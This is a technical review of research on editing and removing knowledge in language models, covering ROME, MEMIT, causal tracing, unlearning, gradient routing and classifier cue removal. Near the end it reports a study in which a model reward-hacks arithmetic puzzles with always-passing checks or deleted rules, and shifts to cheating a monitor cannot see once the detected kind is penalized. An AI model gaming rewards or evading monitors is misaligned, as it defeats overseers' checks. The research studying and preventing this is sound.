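Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that much later work builds on, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They began with causal tracing on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15 alone, at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect there came from feed-forward layers, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

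From this, Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model take in a representation of the subject and add the properties the model has learned about it, and that attention heads in later layers then copy the relevant property to the end of the prompt. This is a claim about function as well as location. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact equally well.

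ROME treats one weight matrix in a feed-forward layer, W, as a lookup table. The matrix turns a list of numbers that represents the subject (a key) into a list that carries its properties (a value). To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, an engineer takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the name after 50 short random openings, and average the activations that enter the matrix. This gives the subject's key, s.
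2. Search for a value, t, that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that s produces t, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

new W = W + (t − Ws)(C⁻¹s)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹s)ᵀs)

C is a matrix that records which directions are common among the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. For any other key k, the edit shifts the layer's output by the same vector, t − Ws, multiplied by

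share = (C⁻¹s)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹s)ᵀs)

The share is 1 for the Space Needle itself. Suppose, for illustration, that its key is (1, 1) and another landmark's key is (1, 0). Without C in the formula, the other landmark would receive half of the shift. If the first number is large for most subjects, so that C has diagonal entries 9 and 1 and zeros elsewhere, the other landmark's share is only (1/9) / (10/9) = 0.1. The formula therefore attaches the edit mainly to what is distinctive about the Space Needle's key.

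ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. MEMIT spreads the change over the layers that tracing identifies, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT also minimizes the total error over old and new facts, whereas ROME requires the new fact to be stored exactly.

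Both methods use tracing to choose layers once per model, not once per fact. Engineers can even skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgments, applied ROME to GPT-2 XL without tracing, at a software library's default layer.

### Testing the edit

Meng and colleagues tested each edit on the original prompt, on paraphrases and on neighboring facts, such as the locations of other Seattle landmarks. They built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, for these tests. Each record supplies a false answer to which the model initially assigns a low probability, because it would be too easy to make the model give an answer that was already fairly probable.

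For the first two tests, the original scores measure how often the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. For neighboring facts, they measure how often the correct answer stays more probable than the new one. The table gives the results in percent for single edits to GPT-J.

| Method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
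| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning adds the new fact but corrupts most related facts. Limiting the weight changes protects the related facts, but the model then fails to give the new fact for about half of the reworded prompts. ROME avoids both problems. In one example, Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. An editing method called MEND also changed the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist, to medicine, while ROME left the model's answer about Millikan unchanged.

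ROME breaks down when an engineer applies it repeatedly to the same model. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, it scored about 50 percent on each of three tests, which covered the original prompts, paraphrases and neighboring facts. MEMIT scored 98.9, 88.6 and 73.7 percent on the same tests. Fine-tuning scored 99.4, 77.0 and 46.9 percent, but the model could no longer write normal text. Scores based on comparing two probabilities can miss that kind of damage.

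Hase and colleagues rescaled the three measures so that each runs from 0 to 1. In these formulas, p is the probability the model gives to the new, false answer:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

neighborhood score = 1 − |p after − p before| / (0.5 + |p before − 0.5|)

The paraphrase score applies the first formula to reworded prompts and averages the results. If an edit raises the new answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the rewrite score is 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement. If the same edit raises that answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.28 for a neighboring subject, the neighborhood score is 1 − 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.8.

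### Tracing a fact does not show where to edit it

To check their theory, Meng and colleagues ran ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL. Edits around layer 18, within the region that tracing had identified, carried over best to paraphrases, and they took this as confirmation. But the match was between averages over many facts, so it did not establish whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it.

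Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They computed each fact's tracing score at each layer, then used ROME to edit the fact at nine layers, one at a time. If it helps to edit a fact where the model stores it, edits should work best at layers with high tracing scores.

They found no such pattern. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing score and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where tracing scores were higher. At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all facts and layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8 percent.

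Much of the variance behind the 94.7 percent figure probably reflects failure at the last layer, since ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every other tested layer. That left tracing little to explain. For paraphrase scores, which had more room to vary, the choice of layer explained just 27.9 percent of the variance, and tracing added only 2.4 points. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. It even held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a precise location should have been most useful.

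Tracing may be a poor guide to inserting a false fact but more useful for other kinds of edit. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the problem, using ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Their example prompt names the Autonomous University of Madrid and ends with "is located in", and the correct answer is Spain. The last column gives the most that tracing added, with any of the four methods, to the variance explained by the choice of layer.

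| Problem | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce whatever the model answers when the name is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Produce "Spain" even when the name is noisy | 3.2 |

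Fact forcing has little practical use. Hase and colleagues included it because it resembles tracing most closely, with the same noisy input and the same target. Even for fact forcing, an engineer would get better results by always editing an early-to-middle layer than by using tracing scores to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where activations carry information about the answer while the model processes a prompt, as tracing does, is different from finding where a change to the weights can best alter that answer. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They offer this only as a hypothesis. Swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, which counts against the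 hypothesis because it suggests that it should matter where information enters.

The hypothesis is close to Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture about the middle layers. If it is right, ROME doesn't need to find the layer that already holds a fact. Locating each fact separately did not help, but tracing was still useful in designing the method because it pointed to a rough location for facts in general, the last token of the subject's name. Edits there work better on average than edits at other tokens.

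### A successful edit does not prove the location

Many researchers also reason in the opposite direction: if editing a component changes behavior as expected, they conclude that they had found the right place. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests this reasoning on truthfulness in general, not on individual facts.

An earlier method used probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, whose activations best distinguished truthful answers from false ones. Steering these heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment and, as a control, also steered 16 sets of 16 randomly chosen heads. Steering the probe-selected heads worked far better, which seemed to show that the choice of heads mattered.

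Wang and Veitch then replaced simple steering with the best edit they could train for the same heads, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. Trained edits at the probe-selected heads worked about as well as training with no restriction on which heads to change, but so did trained edits at many of the random sets. When they sampled 24 single heads, edits at five of them did as well as the unrestricted training, and probes had performed poorly on all five.

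The original control was misleading because it used a weak edit. The choice of heads and the steering directions came from the same activations, so a head where the probe did badly was also likely to get a noisy steering direction, and would fail for that reason alone. A random-component control is fair only if the edit at the random components is as good as the one at the chosen components.

Wang and Veitch go further, arguing that successful edits alone provide little or no evidence of where a behavior is located. Their experiment supports this for trained edits, which can apparently install a behavior in many places. It is less relevant to ablation, which can only remove something the model already computes. The probe-selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have had some special connection to how the model rates fixed answers.

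Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised a different doubt in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* Damai Dai and colleagues had claimed that a model stores each fact in a few "knowledge neurons", typically two to five. Niu and colleagues applied the same search method to English grammar in BERT and found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those", so the method was evidently finding something broader than facts. Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities but seldom changed which word the model preferred.

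Niu and colleagues then tested ROME with questions that go beyond paraphrase. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also say that Canada is the country whose capital is Rome. An edit about who treats a "toothache" should also apply to "tooth pain". ROME did badly on both kinds of question. In GPT-2 XL, edits to capital cities worked at least 96 percent of the time on the original wording but only about a quarter of the time on the reversed statement. They also cite earlier work in which edits held for about 90 percent of paraphrases but only 50 percent of questions that required a further inference. For example, if someone edits a person's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should say that the person studied in Boston, not Dublin.

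Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use, not knowledge. That conclusion depends partly on what counts as knowledge, since the unedited model may also store the two directions of a fact separately. Meng and colleagues had already warned that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Their theory predicts this, because the edit attaches the new answer to the key for "Canada", and a prompt about Rome produces a different key. A rough account of the layers' functional role was enough to predict the failure, although an engineer would also have found it by trying the reversed question.

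### Looking a fact up and reading it out

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they blame output tracing in general, not localization. A component can have a large effect on the output either by looking up a fact or by extracting a fact that earlier layers looked up and formatting it as an answer. They expected output tracing to favor the extraction components, whose effect on the output is more direct. Editing those components would leave the old fact available inside the model, and a differently worded prompt might still bring it out.

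They therefore searched for the lookup layers in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, starting from a theory in earlier research that divides factual recall into a lookup stage and an extraction stage.

For the simpler of their two searches, Guo and colleagues used 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, the model was presumably adding the sport to its representation of the athlete. This happened across layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models, so they selected the feed-forward layers in those ranges.

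Probes were unsuitable for CounterFact, where the answers don't fall into a few categories, so Guo and colleagues used path patching instead. They first looked for components that directly affect the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, and took these to be the extraction components. They then patched the paths from feed-forward layers into these components, and classified the layers with the largest effects along those paths as the lookup layers.

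To edit a fact, they fine-tuned only the selected components, penalizing changes to other facts and worse performance on ordinary text. They compared the lookup layers with components chosen by output tracing, random components, all feed-forward layers, and the whole model. The output-tracing and random selections had as many weights as the lookup layers.

Every selection did almost equally well when the test used the same prompt format as the training. They differed more when Guo and colleagues made the questions multiple choice. In one task, which assigned false sports to 16 or 64 athletes, the models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than those edited by any of the main alternatives.

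In another experiment, the researchers trained models to forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often the models still gave the right answer, so lower numbers are better.

| Components trained | Original prompt (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
| Attribution patching (a faster form of output tracing) | 0.0 | 76.7 |
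| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |

Training the components selected by attribution patching appears to work perfectly on the original prompt, but the model still picks basketball about three-quarters of the time when it appears in a list. Training the lookup layers largely prevents this, but so does training the whole model, which requires no localization. Training random components is a weak comparison because it failed even on the original prompt. Guo and colleagues tuned the training settings for causal tracing, the lookup layers and the whole model, then reused those settings for the other selections.

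Guo and colleagues also ran a relearning test on the edited athletes. They retrained each model briefly on the true sports of half of them, then asked about the other half. If an edit has removed the facts, retraining on some athletes should not help the model with the others. The models recovered up to 63 percent of the forgotten facts after edits guided by output tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. The gap is large, although the 63 percent figure overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time.

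The gap is much smaller compared with methods that use no localization. Guo and colleagues report in an appendix that training the whole model, all feed-forward layers or random components was "competitive" with training the lookup layers on the relearning test. On CounterFact, relearning recovered no more than 7 percent whichever components were trained, so that test could hardly distinguish between the methods. The relearning results therefore support the claim that output tracing can mislead an engineer more strongly than the claim that finding the lookup layers is necessary.

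There is also some doubt about why output tracing did worse. For a set of 16 CounterFact edits in Gemma-2-9B, causal tracing selected 36 percent of the weights in the lookup layers and 30 percent of those in the extraction components. Attribution patching fits the theory better, since it selected 9 percent of the lookup weights and at least half of the extraction weights.

Probes could still read the old sport almost perfectly from early layers after edits guided by output tracing, but much less well after lookup-layer edits. This also fits the theory, but it follows partly from the method. Guo and colleagues chose the lookup layers because probes could read the sport there, so editing those layers was likely to affect what probes could read. The multiple-choice results are better evidence because they measure behavior that wasn't used to choose the layers.

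### What knowledge of the role added

Hase and colleagues and Guo and colleagues can both be right. Hase and colleagues showed that tracing scores don't predict whether an edit will work on a given fact. They tested edits with paraphrases that kept the original style of prompt. Guo and colleagues also found little difference between locations on that kind of test. They found a large difference only when they changed the form of the question or retrained the model.

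As in the toy network described earlier, a score for the effect on the output doesn't distinguish lookup from extraction. Guo and colleagues had to examine intermediate states to tell them apart, which they did with probes and path patching. In this sense, knowing functional roles improved on a score for location.

This knowledge was still limited. People supplied the idea that recall has a lookup stage and an extraction stage, and the researchers used it to decide what to measure. They then assigned roles to layers based on the measurements. They didn't need to work out how layer 5 connects a particular athlete with baseball, or explain the model well enough for a person to predict its answers. Path patching is itself a form of causal localization, applied to the connections between components. The probes provided only correlations, and a person judged where their accuracy rose.

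A simpler rule, editing a fixed block of early feed-forward layers, might also have worked. Hase and colleagues had already recommended editing an early-to-middle feed-forward layer regardless of the tracing scores, and the lookup layers for sports were early feed-forward layers. Guo and colleagues compared the lookup layers with random feed-forward layers but not with a fixed early block. If a fixed block did equally well across models, an engineer could use it without identifying any component's role.

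### Repeated edits, newer models and retrieval

An engineer who maintains a model will need to make many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that scores on neighboring facts fell continuously as edits to GPT-J accumulated, whether the edits were made with ROME or MEMIT. ROME was also more prone than MEMIT to disabling the model with a single edit.

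Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a reason for this damage in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. A model's activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scale of the largest variation was more than 100 million times that of the smallest. They compare an edit's effect with the normal variation in each direction:

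relative change = size of the change / typical size of the activation in that direction

Suppose an edit adds 0.01 to activations in each of two directions. If activations in the first direction typically have a size of 10, the relative change is 0.001, which is probably harmless. If those in the second typically have a size of 0.001, the relative change is 10. An edit to a few weights can therefore distort part of what later layers receive. After 1,000 successive MEMIT edits, Ren and colleagues found the largest relative changes in the directions with the least normal variation. They do not assume that these directions carry anything meaningful, so their calculation shows that the model is vulnerable but not which abilities it will lose.

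The usual tests can also overstate how well edits work. Many use teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct earlier words of an answer while checking the later ones. If the new answer is "New York City", the model gets credit for producing "City" after "New York", even if it would have started with "Boston" on its own. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that every editing method scored lower when the model had to generate the whole answer itself, and that the weaker methods lost the most.

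Edits may not survive further training either. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that editing performance fell by an average of 38.1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, and by 28.7 percent after LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. There were exceptions. In one case, fine-tuning on unrelated data made some failed edits succeed. A company that corrects a model and later fine-tunes it for a new product would have to test the corrections again.

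The main engineering baseline for updating facts is retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged. The engineer stores new facts in a searchable collection, and the system adds the relevant ones to the prompt before the model answers. Ren and colleagues compared a simple version of retrieval with methods that edit the weights, varying the complexity of the facts, the number of edits and the abilities tested. Retrieval did better than every weight-editing method in all the conditions they tried. The edits also consistently damaged the models' core abilities.

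Retrieval doesn't require anyone to trace the model, find its lookup layers or explain how it recalls facts. However, it requires a search for every question, whereas an edited model runs at its original speed. Retrieval also leaves the old fact in the weights. That hardly matters if the goal is a correct answer about a company's new chief executive, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the added text.

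## Removing knowledge so that it does not return

Removing knowledge is harder than editing a fact, because a model can stop giving an answer that is still stored in its weights. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of fine-tuning by someone trying to recover the knowledge. If knowing where a model stores something is useful, it should help with removing it.

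### The procedure

The engineer starts with a forget set, which contains what the model should lose (such as questions about a person's phone number with the correct answers), and a retain set, which contains what it should keep. This step requires no knowledge of the network's internals, but the choice of examples matters. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared image classifiers after unlearning with classifiers retrained without the deleted images. When they made a network unlearn the handwritten digit 9, accuracy fell most on the digits that the network represents most like a 9. For a simple linear model, they proved that the extra error on a retained example grows roughly with the square of its overlap with the deleted one, so an overlap of 0.9 causes about nine times as much extra error as an overlap of 0.3. An average over the retain set can hide this damage,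 so the tests should include examples that the network represents much like the deleted ones.

Next, the engineer decides which weights may change, the only step that uses information about where the knowledge is stored. Many methods allow all the weights to change. Localized unlearning scores components by their connection to the forget set and changes only the high-scoring ones, in the hope of sparing other knowledge.

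The engineer then updates the weights, usually in one of these ways:

- Gradient ascent makes the answers in the forget set less probable. Gradient difference does the same while also training on the retain set.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget-set answers as examples of bad responses. It pushes less hard as they become improbable, which limits damage to the rest of the model.
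- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations on forget-set text toward a fixed random direction.

Finally, the engineer asks the model the forget-set questions in their original wording and in paraphrase, tests it on the facts it should retain and on general ability, and runs a relearning test. Many benchmarks test only the model's outputs.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that such benchmarks can miss knowledge that remains in a model's weights. By working out which words each weight vector made more probable, they found hundreds of vectors in two open models that each corresponded to a recognizable concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model ran. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made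 the models less vulnerable to attack. Readable labels helped to find the right weights here, though they gave only each vector's topic and not how the model used it.

### Does the right region matter?

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about unlearning that Hase and colleagues had asked about editing. They used two models, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct, and 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, a tenth of which formed the forget set. They selected value vectors, the vectors that neurons in a feed-forward layer add to the layer's output in proportion to their activations. Each neuron has one.

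Stronger unlearning removes more of the forget set but also damages the model more, so a comparison at a single setting can favor either method. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in varying proportions and plotted forgetting against retention. Their main measure is the area under this curve. They also recorded a standard forgetting score when the model kept 95 percent of its general ability. Higher is better on both measures, so a score of −14 is better than −16.

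The first experiment tested three published localization methods. Each selected 10 percent of the value vectors for an NPO update, and the control updated a random 10 percent.

| Vectors updated | LLaMA, area | LLaMA, forgetting score | OLMo2, area | OLMo2, forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
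| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random vectors did better in every comparison. In three follow-up experiments on LLaMA, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random selection in two, but a worse forgetting score in all three.

These methods may simply have picked the wrong vectors. To rule that out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right ones:

1. They trained a model on the retain set, allowing every weight to change.
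2. They chose 10 percent of the value vectors at random and trained the model on the forget set, allowing only those vectors to change.
3. They ran unlearning twice from this point, once on the vectors that had learned the forget set (the oracle) and once on a different random 10 percent.

The oracle had no reliable advantage. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, every p-value was above 0.3. With NPO on LLaMA, for example, the area was 0.619 for the oracle and 0.625 for the random vectors. Five repetitions are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the average difference in area was never more than 0.018.

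Ordinary unlearning specifies only what the model's outputs should be, so it might not benefit from knowing the correct location. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained each feed-forward layer to reproduce the outputs it gave before the model was trained on the forget set. Updating random vectors again worked about as well as updating the correct ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of weights has to change, since changes to several different regions can produce the same result.

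Some evidence points the other way. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani et al., 2025) reports that its method of choosing critical weights gives better trade-offs than earlier localization strategies. But this improvement shows little if choosing weights at random also beats those strategies.

A more serious gap is that Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention but not relearning. If an engineer updates the wrong vectors, the update may only cancel out the facts, which remain stored in the original vectors. The outputs would look the same as after true erasure.

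### Personal data in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran a retraining test on knowledge whose location in the model was known. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 percent of the eligible weights, with no overlap. Each person had details such as an email address, birth city, phone number and driver's license number. They then continued training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of this personal data and ordinary text. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. When each group had only 1 or 2 percent of the weights, the models memorized too little of the data to be useful.

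Three of the groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the data to be removed was in 15 percent of the eligible weights. Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing methods:

- SimNPO, a version of NPO that adjusts for the length of the answer, doesn't use localization.
- AlphaEdit builds on the fact-editing methods ROME and MEMIT. It changes a few early-to-middle feed-forward layers, and only in directions that should leave other knowledge alone.
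- MemFlex updates the modules where the gradients for the forget and retain sets diverge.

They compared these with an oracle, OracleGrad, which applied gradient difference to the correct 15 percent of the weights.

To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues gave each weight a score, such as how much it changed during unlearning. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget region scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. Suppose two weights inside the region change by 0.5 and 0.2, and two outside it change by 0.3 and 0.1. The inside weight has the larger change in three of the four possible pairs, so precision is 0.75. A method that changes weights without regard to the region has a precision of 0.5. The researchers tried several scores, including whether a change reversed the one made during memorization, and reported each method's best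 result.

The table gives results for email addresses. The match columns show how much of the correct answer the model still reproduced. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Method | Match on forget set, 1B (%) | Match on retain set, 1B (%) | MMLU change, 1B (points) | MMLU change, 7B (points) | Precision, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
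| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | −28.8 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | −1.5 | 0.915 |

The oracle's precision is high by design, since it could change only the weights in the region. The more informative result is that a simple update in the right place removed nearly all of the addresses and kept the data meant to be retained. SimNPO, the best of the ordinary methods, changed weights inside and outside the region almost indiscriminately, and it lowered the larger model's general knowledge score by nearly 29 points.

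For the relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues retrained each model to answer questions about other people whose data it had memorized, then counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. On email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share, SimNPO leaked some, and the oracle leaked the fewest. The methods had ranked in the same order on the earlier output tests for the 1B model, but not for the 7B model, where MemFlex and the oracle had both reduced the match on forgotten addresses to 1.6 percent and SimNPO only to 9.8 percent.

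### Location without meaning

The oracle's weights had no readable meaning because Boglioni and colleagues had drawn them individually at random. A classifier trained to tell which weights belonged to which region did barely better than guessing. The oracle therefore had a correct location but no functional role or explanation. In this artificial case, the location alone was enough for a simple update to remove the addresses and make them hard to recover.

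The result may not carry over to ordinary models, because this training confined each group's data to a small region, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not store a memory in any one place. They also made the task easier by always using different kinds of data for the forget and retain sets, such as email addresses and license numbers, because some methods did badly when both sets contained the same kind. The oracle's advantage in the relearning test did not extend to the numerical fields, phone and driver's license numbers, where SimNPO was equally resistant.

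The oracle differed from SimNPO in both where and how it changed the weights, and Boglioni and colleagues also report no control that applies the oracle's update to a random 15 percent. Lee and colleagues included that kind of control and found no benefit from the right location, but they did not test relearning. Testing relearning in their experiment, for both the right location and the control, would show whether the right location makes removal last.

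The two studies also differed in where the retained knowledge was stored. In LACUNA, the retained people's data was in separate weights, so an update limited to the forget region could hardly affect it. Lee and colleagues had trained every weight on the retain set, including those that later learned the forget set, so their oracle lacked this protection. An ordinary model is probably closer to theirs in this respect. Guo and colleagues provide some evidence that location helps in models trained in the ordinary way. Their lookup-layer edits resisted relearning better than edits guided by output tracing, but not clearly better than training the whole model.

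### Choosing the location before training

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that models are not organized in a way that allows precise removal of knowledge after training. Developers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance where a model will store the knowledge they may want to remove. LACUNA borrowed its training technique from this line of work, which began with *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024).

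In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing limits which weights each example can change. The developer adds spare neurons to the network, trains it so that labeled examples of the unwanted knowledge mainly change those neurons, then deletes the neurons after training. Cloud and colleagues write that fully understanding a model "is not necessary" if developers can control the few mechanisms that matter for safety.

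In one test, they trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general text. They repaired the model with a little general training, then retrained it on two hazardous examples. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the hazardous text, compared with 0.03 on general text.

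The gap was almost as large when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed terms out of the measurement, so the method had also captured related material that nobody had labeled. They call this absorption. Once a region of the model handles part of a subject, the model also uses that region for unlabeled text on the subject. This reduces its errors on that text, so training changes the rest of the model less.

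Absorption matters because nobody can label everything. The obvious alternative is to filter the unwanted text out of the training data, but any text the filter misses teaches the model as usual. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much knowledge escapes with an improved version of routing, selective gradient masking (SGTM). Each weight's update follows a simple rule:

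update = −learning rate × mask × gradient

For text labeled as unwanted, the mask is 1 for the removable weights and 0 for all others. Unlabeled text can change any weight. For some of the text safe to keep, the model runs with the removable weights switched off, so it learns to work without them.

One test tried to remove knowledge of Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. One model was trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, but after deletion it retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent as many. This percentage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

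Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, removed its knowledge of biology, and counted how many retraining steps it took to restore that knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
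| SGTM | 350 |

SGTM matched the strict filter while preserving more knowledge of the neighboring subjects, but it needed about 5 or 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general performance. Its small lead over the weaker filter may partly be due to its model being slightly weaker overall, because the later part of its relearning curve matched that of a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early, at the same general performance. The models are tiny by current standards. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help anyone do something dangerous. They also expect that an attacker could still put the missing information in the prompt.

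*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules that a developer can switch on or off, so that a trusted biologist might get knowledge that the public version lacks. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, describes the results as preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

All these methods require the developer to plan for removal before training the model. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that routing can also start later, if the aim is to stop a trained model from learning a new unwanted behavior. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by cheating. They gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic puzzles and asked it to return a solution and the code that checks it. The model could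 cheat by returning a check that always passes, which their monitor detected, or by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, which the monitor missed.

When Ward and colleagues penalized the cheating that the monitor detected, the model switched to the other kind and deleted the rule in about 26 percent of its attempts. Their own method, GRAFT, keeps the reward unchanged but adds two sets of neurons to the model. Flagged attempts can change only one set, which the developer deletes after training. With this method, cheating of all kinds fell nearly to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. As a control, they trained the same two sets without this restriction and deleted one, and the model still cheated about 22 percent of the time. The benefit therefore came from controlling what each set learned, not just from deleting neurons.

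None of this required anyone to know what the deleted neurons computed. People had to supply examples of the unwanted knowledge or behavior, and the training procedure determined where it was stored. But an explanation might help predict when the method will fail. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why GRAFT also prevents cheating that the monitor can't detect, and their experiments don't settle which is right. They note that GRAFT can fail if what the removable neurons learn from detected cheating doesn't carry over to the undetected kind. For now, a developer would have to test for cheating that the monitor misses to find out whether this has happened.

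## Removing a cue the model should not use

In the tasks described so far, examples were enough to define what an engineer wanted to change. A forget set shows what a model should lose, and toxic posts show what it should stop writing. But a classifier can have a fault that none of the available examples reveal. Suppose every X-ray of a patient with pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy X-ray comes from another. A classifier could learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease and still label all of these images correctly.

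*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed repairing such a classifier by having a person examine the features it relies on and remove those that are irrelevant to the task. This is perhaps the practical use of interpretability that most plausibly requires knowing what components mean.

### Two cues that always agree

Marks and colleagues tested their method on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so classifying by gender fit the data as well as classifying by profession.

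| Biography | In the training data? | Correct answer | Answer based on job-related words | Answer based on gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | Yes | Professor | Professor | Professor |
| Female nurse | Yes | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |
| Female professor | No | Professor | Professor | Nurse |
| Male nurse | No | Nurse | Nurse | Professor |

The rules disagree only in the last two rows, so they are equally accurate on the available data. If a classifier uses both cues, ablation can show how much each one contributes to its answers, but on this data both contribute to correct answers, so causal localization doesn't show which cue to remove.

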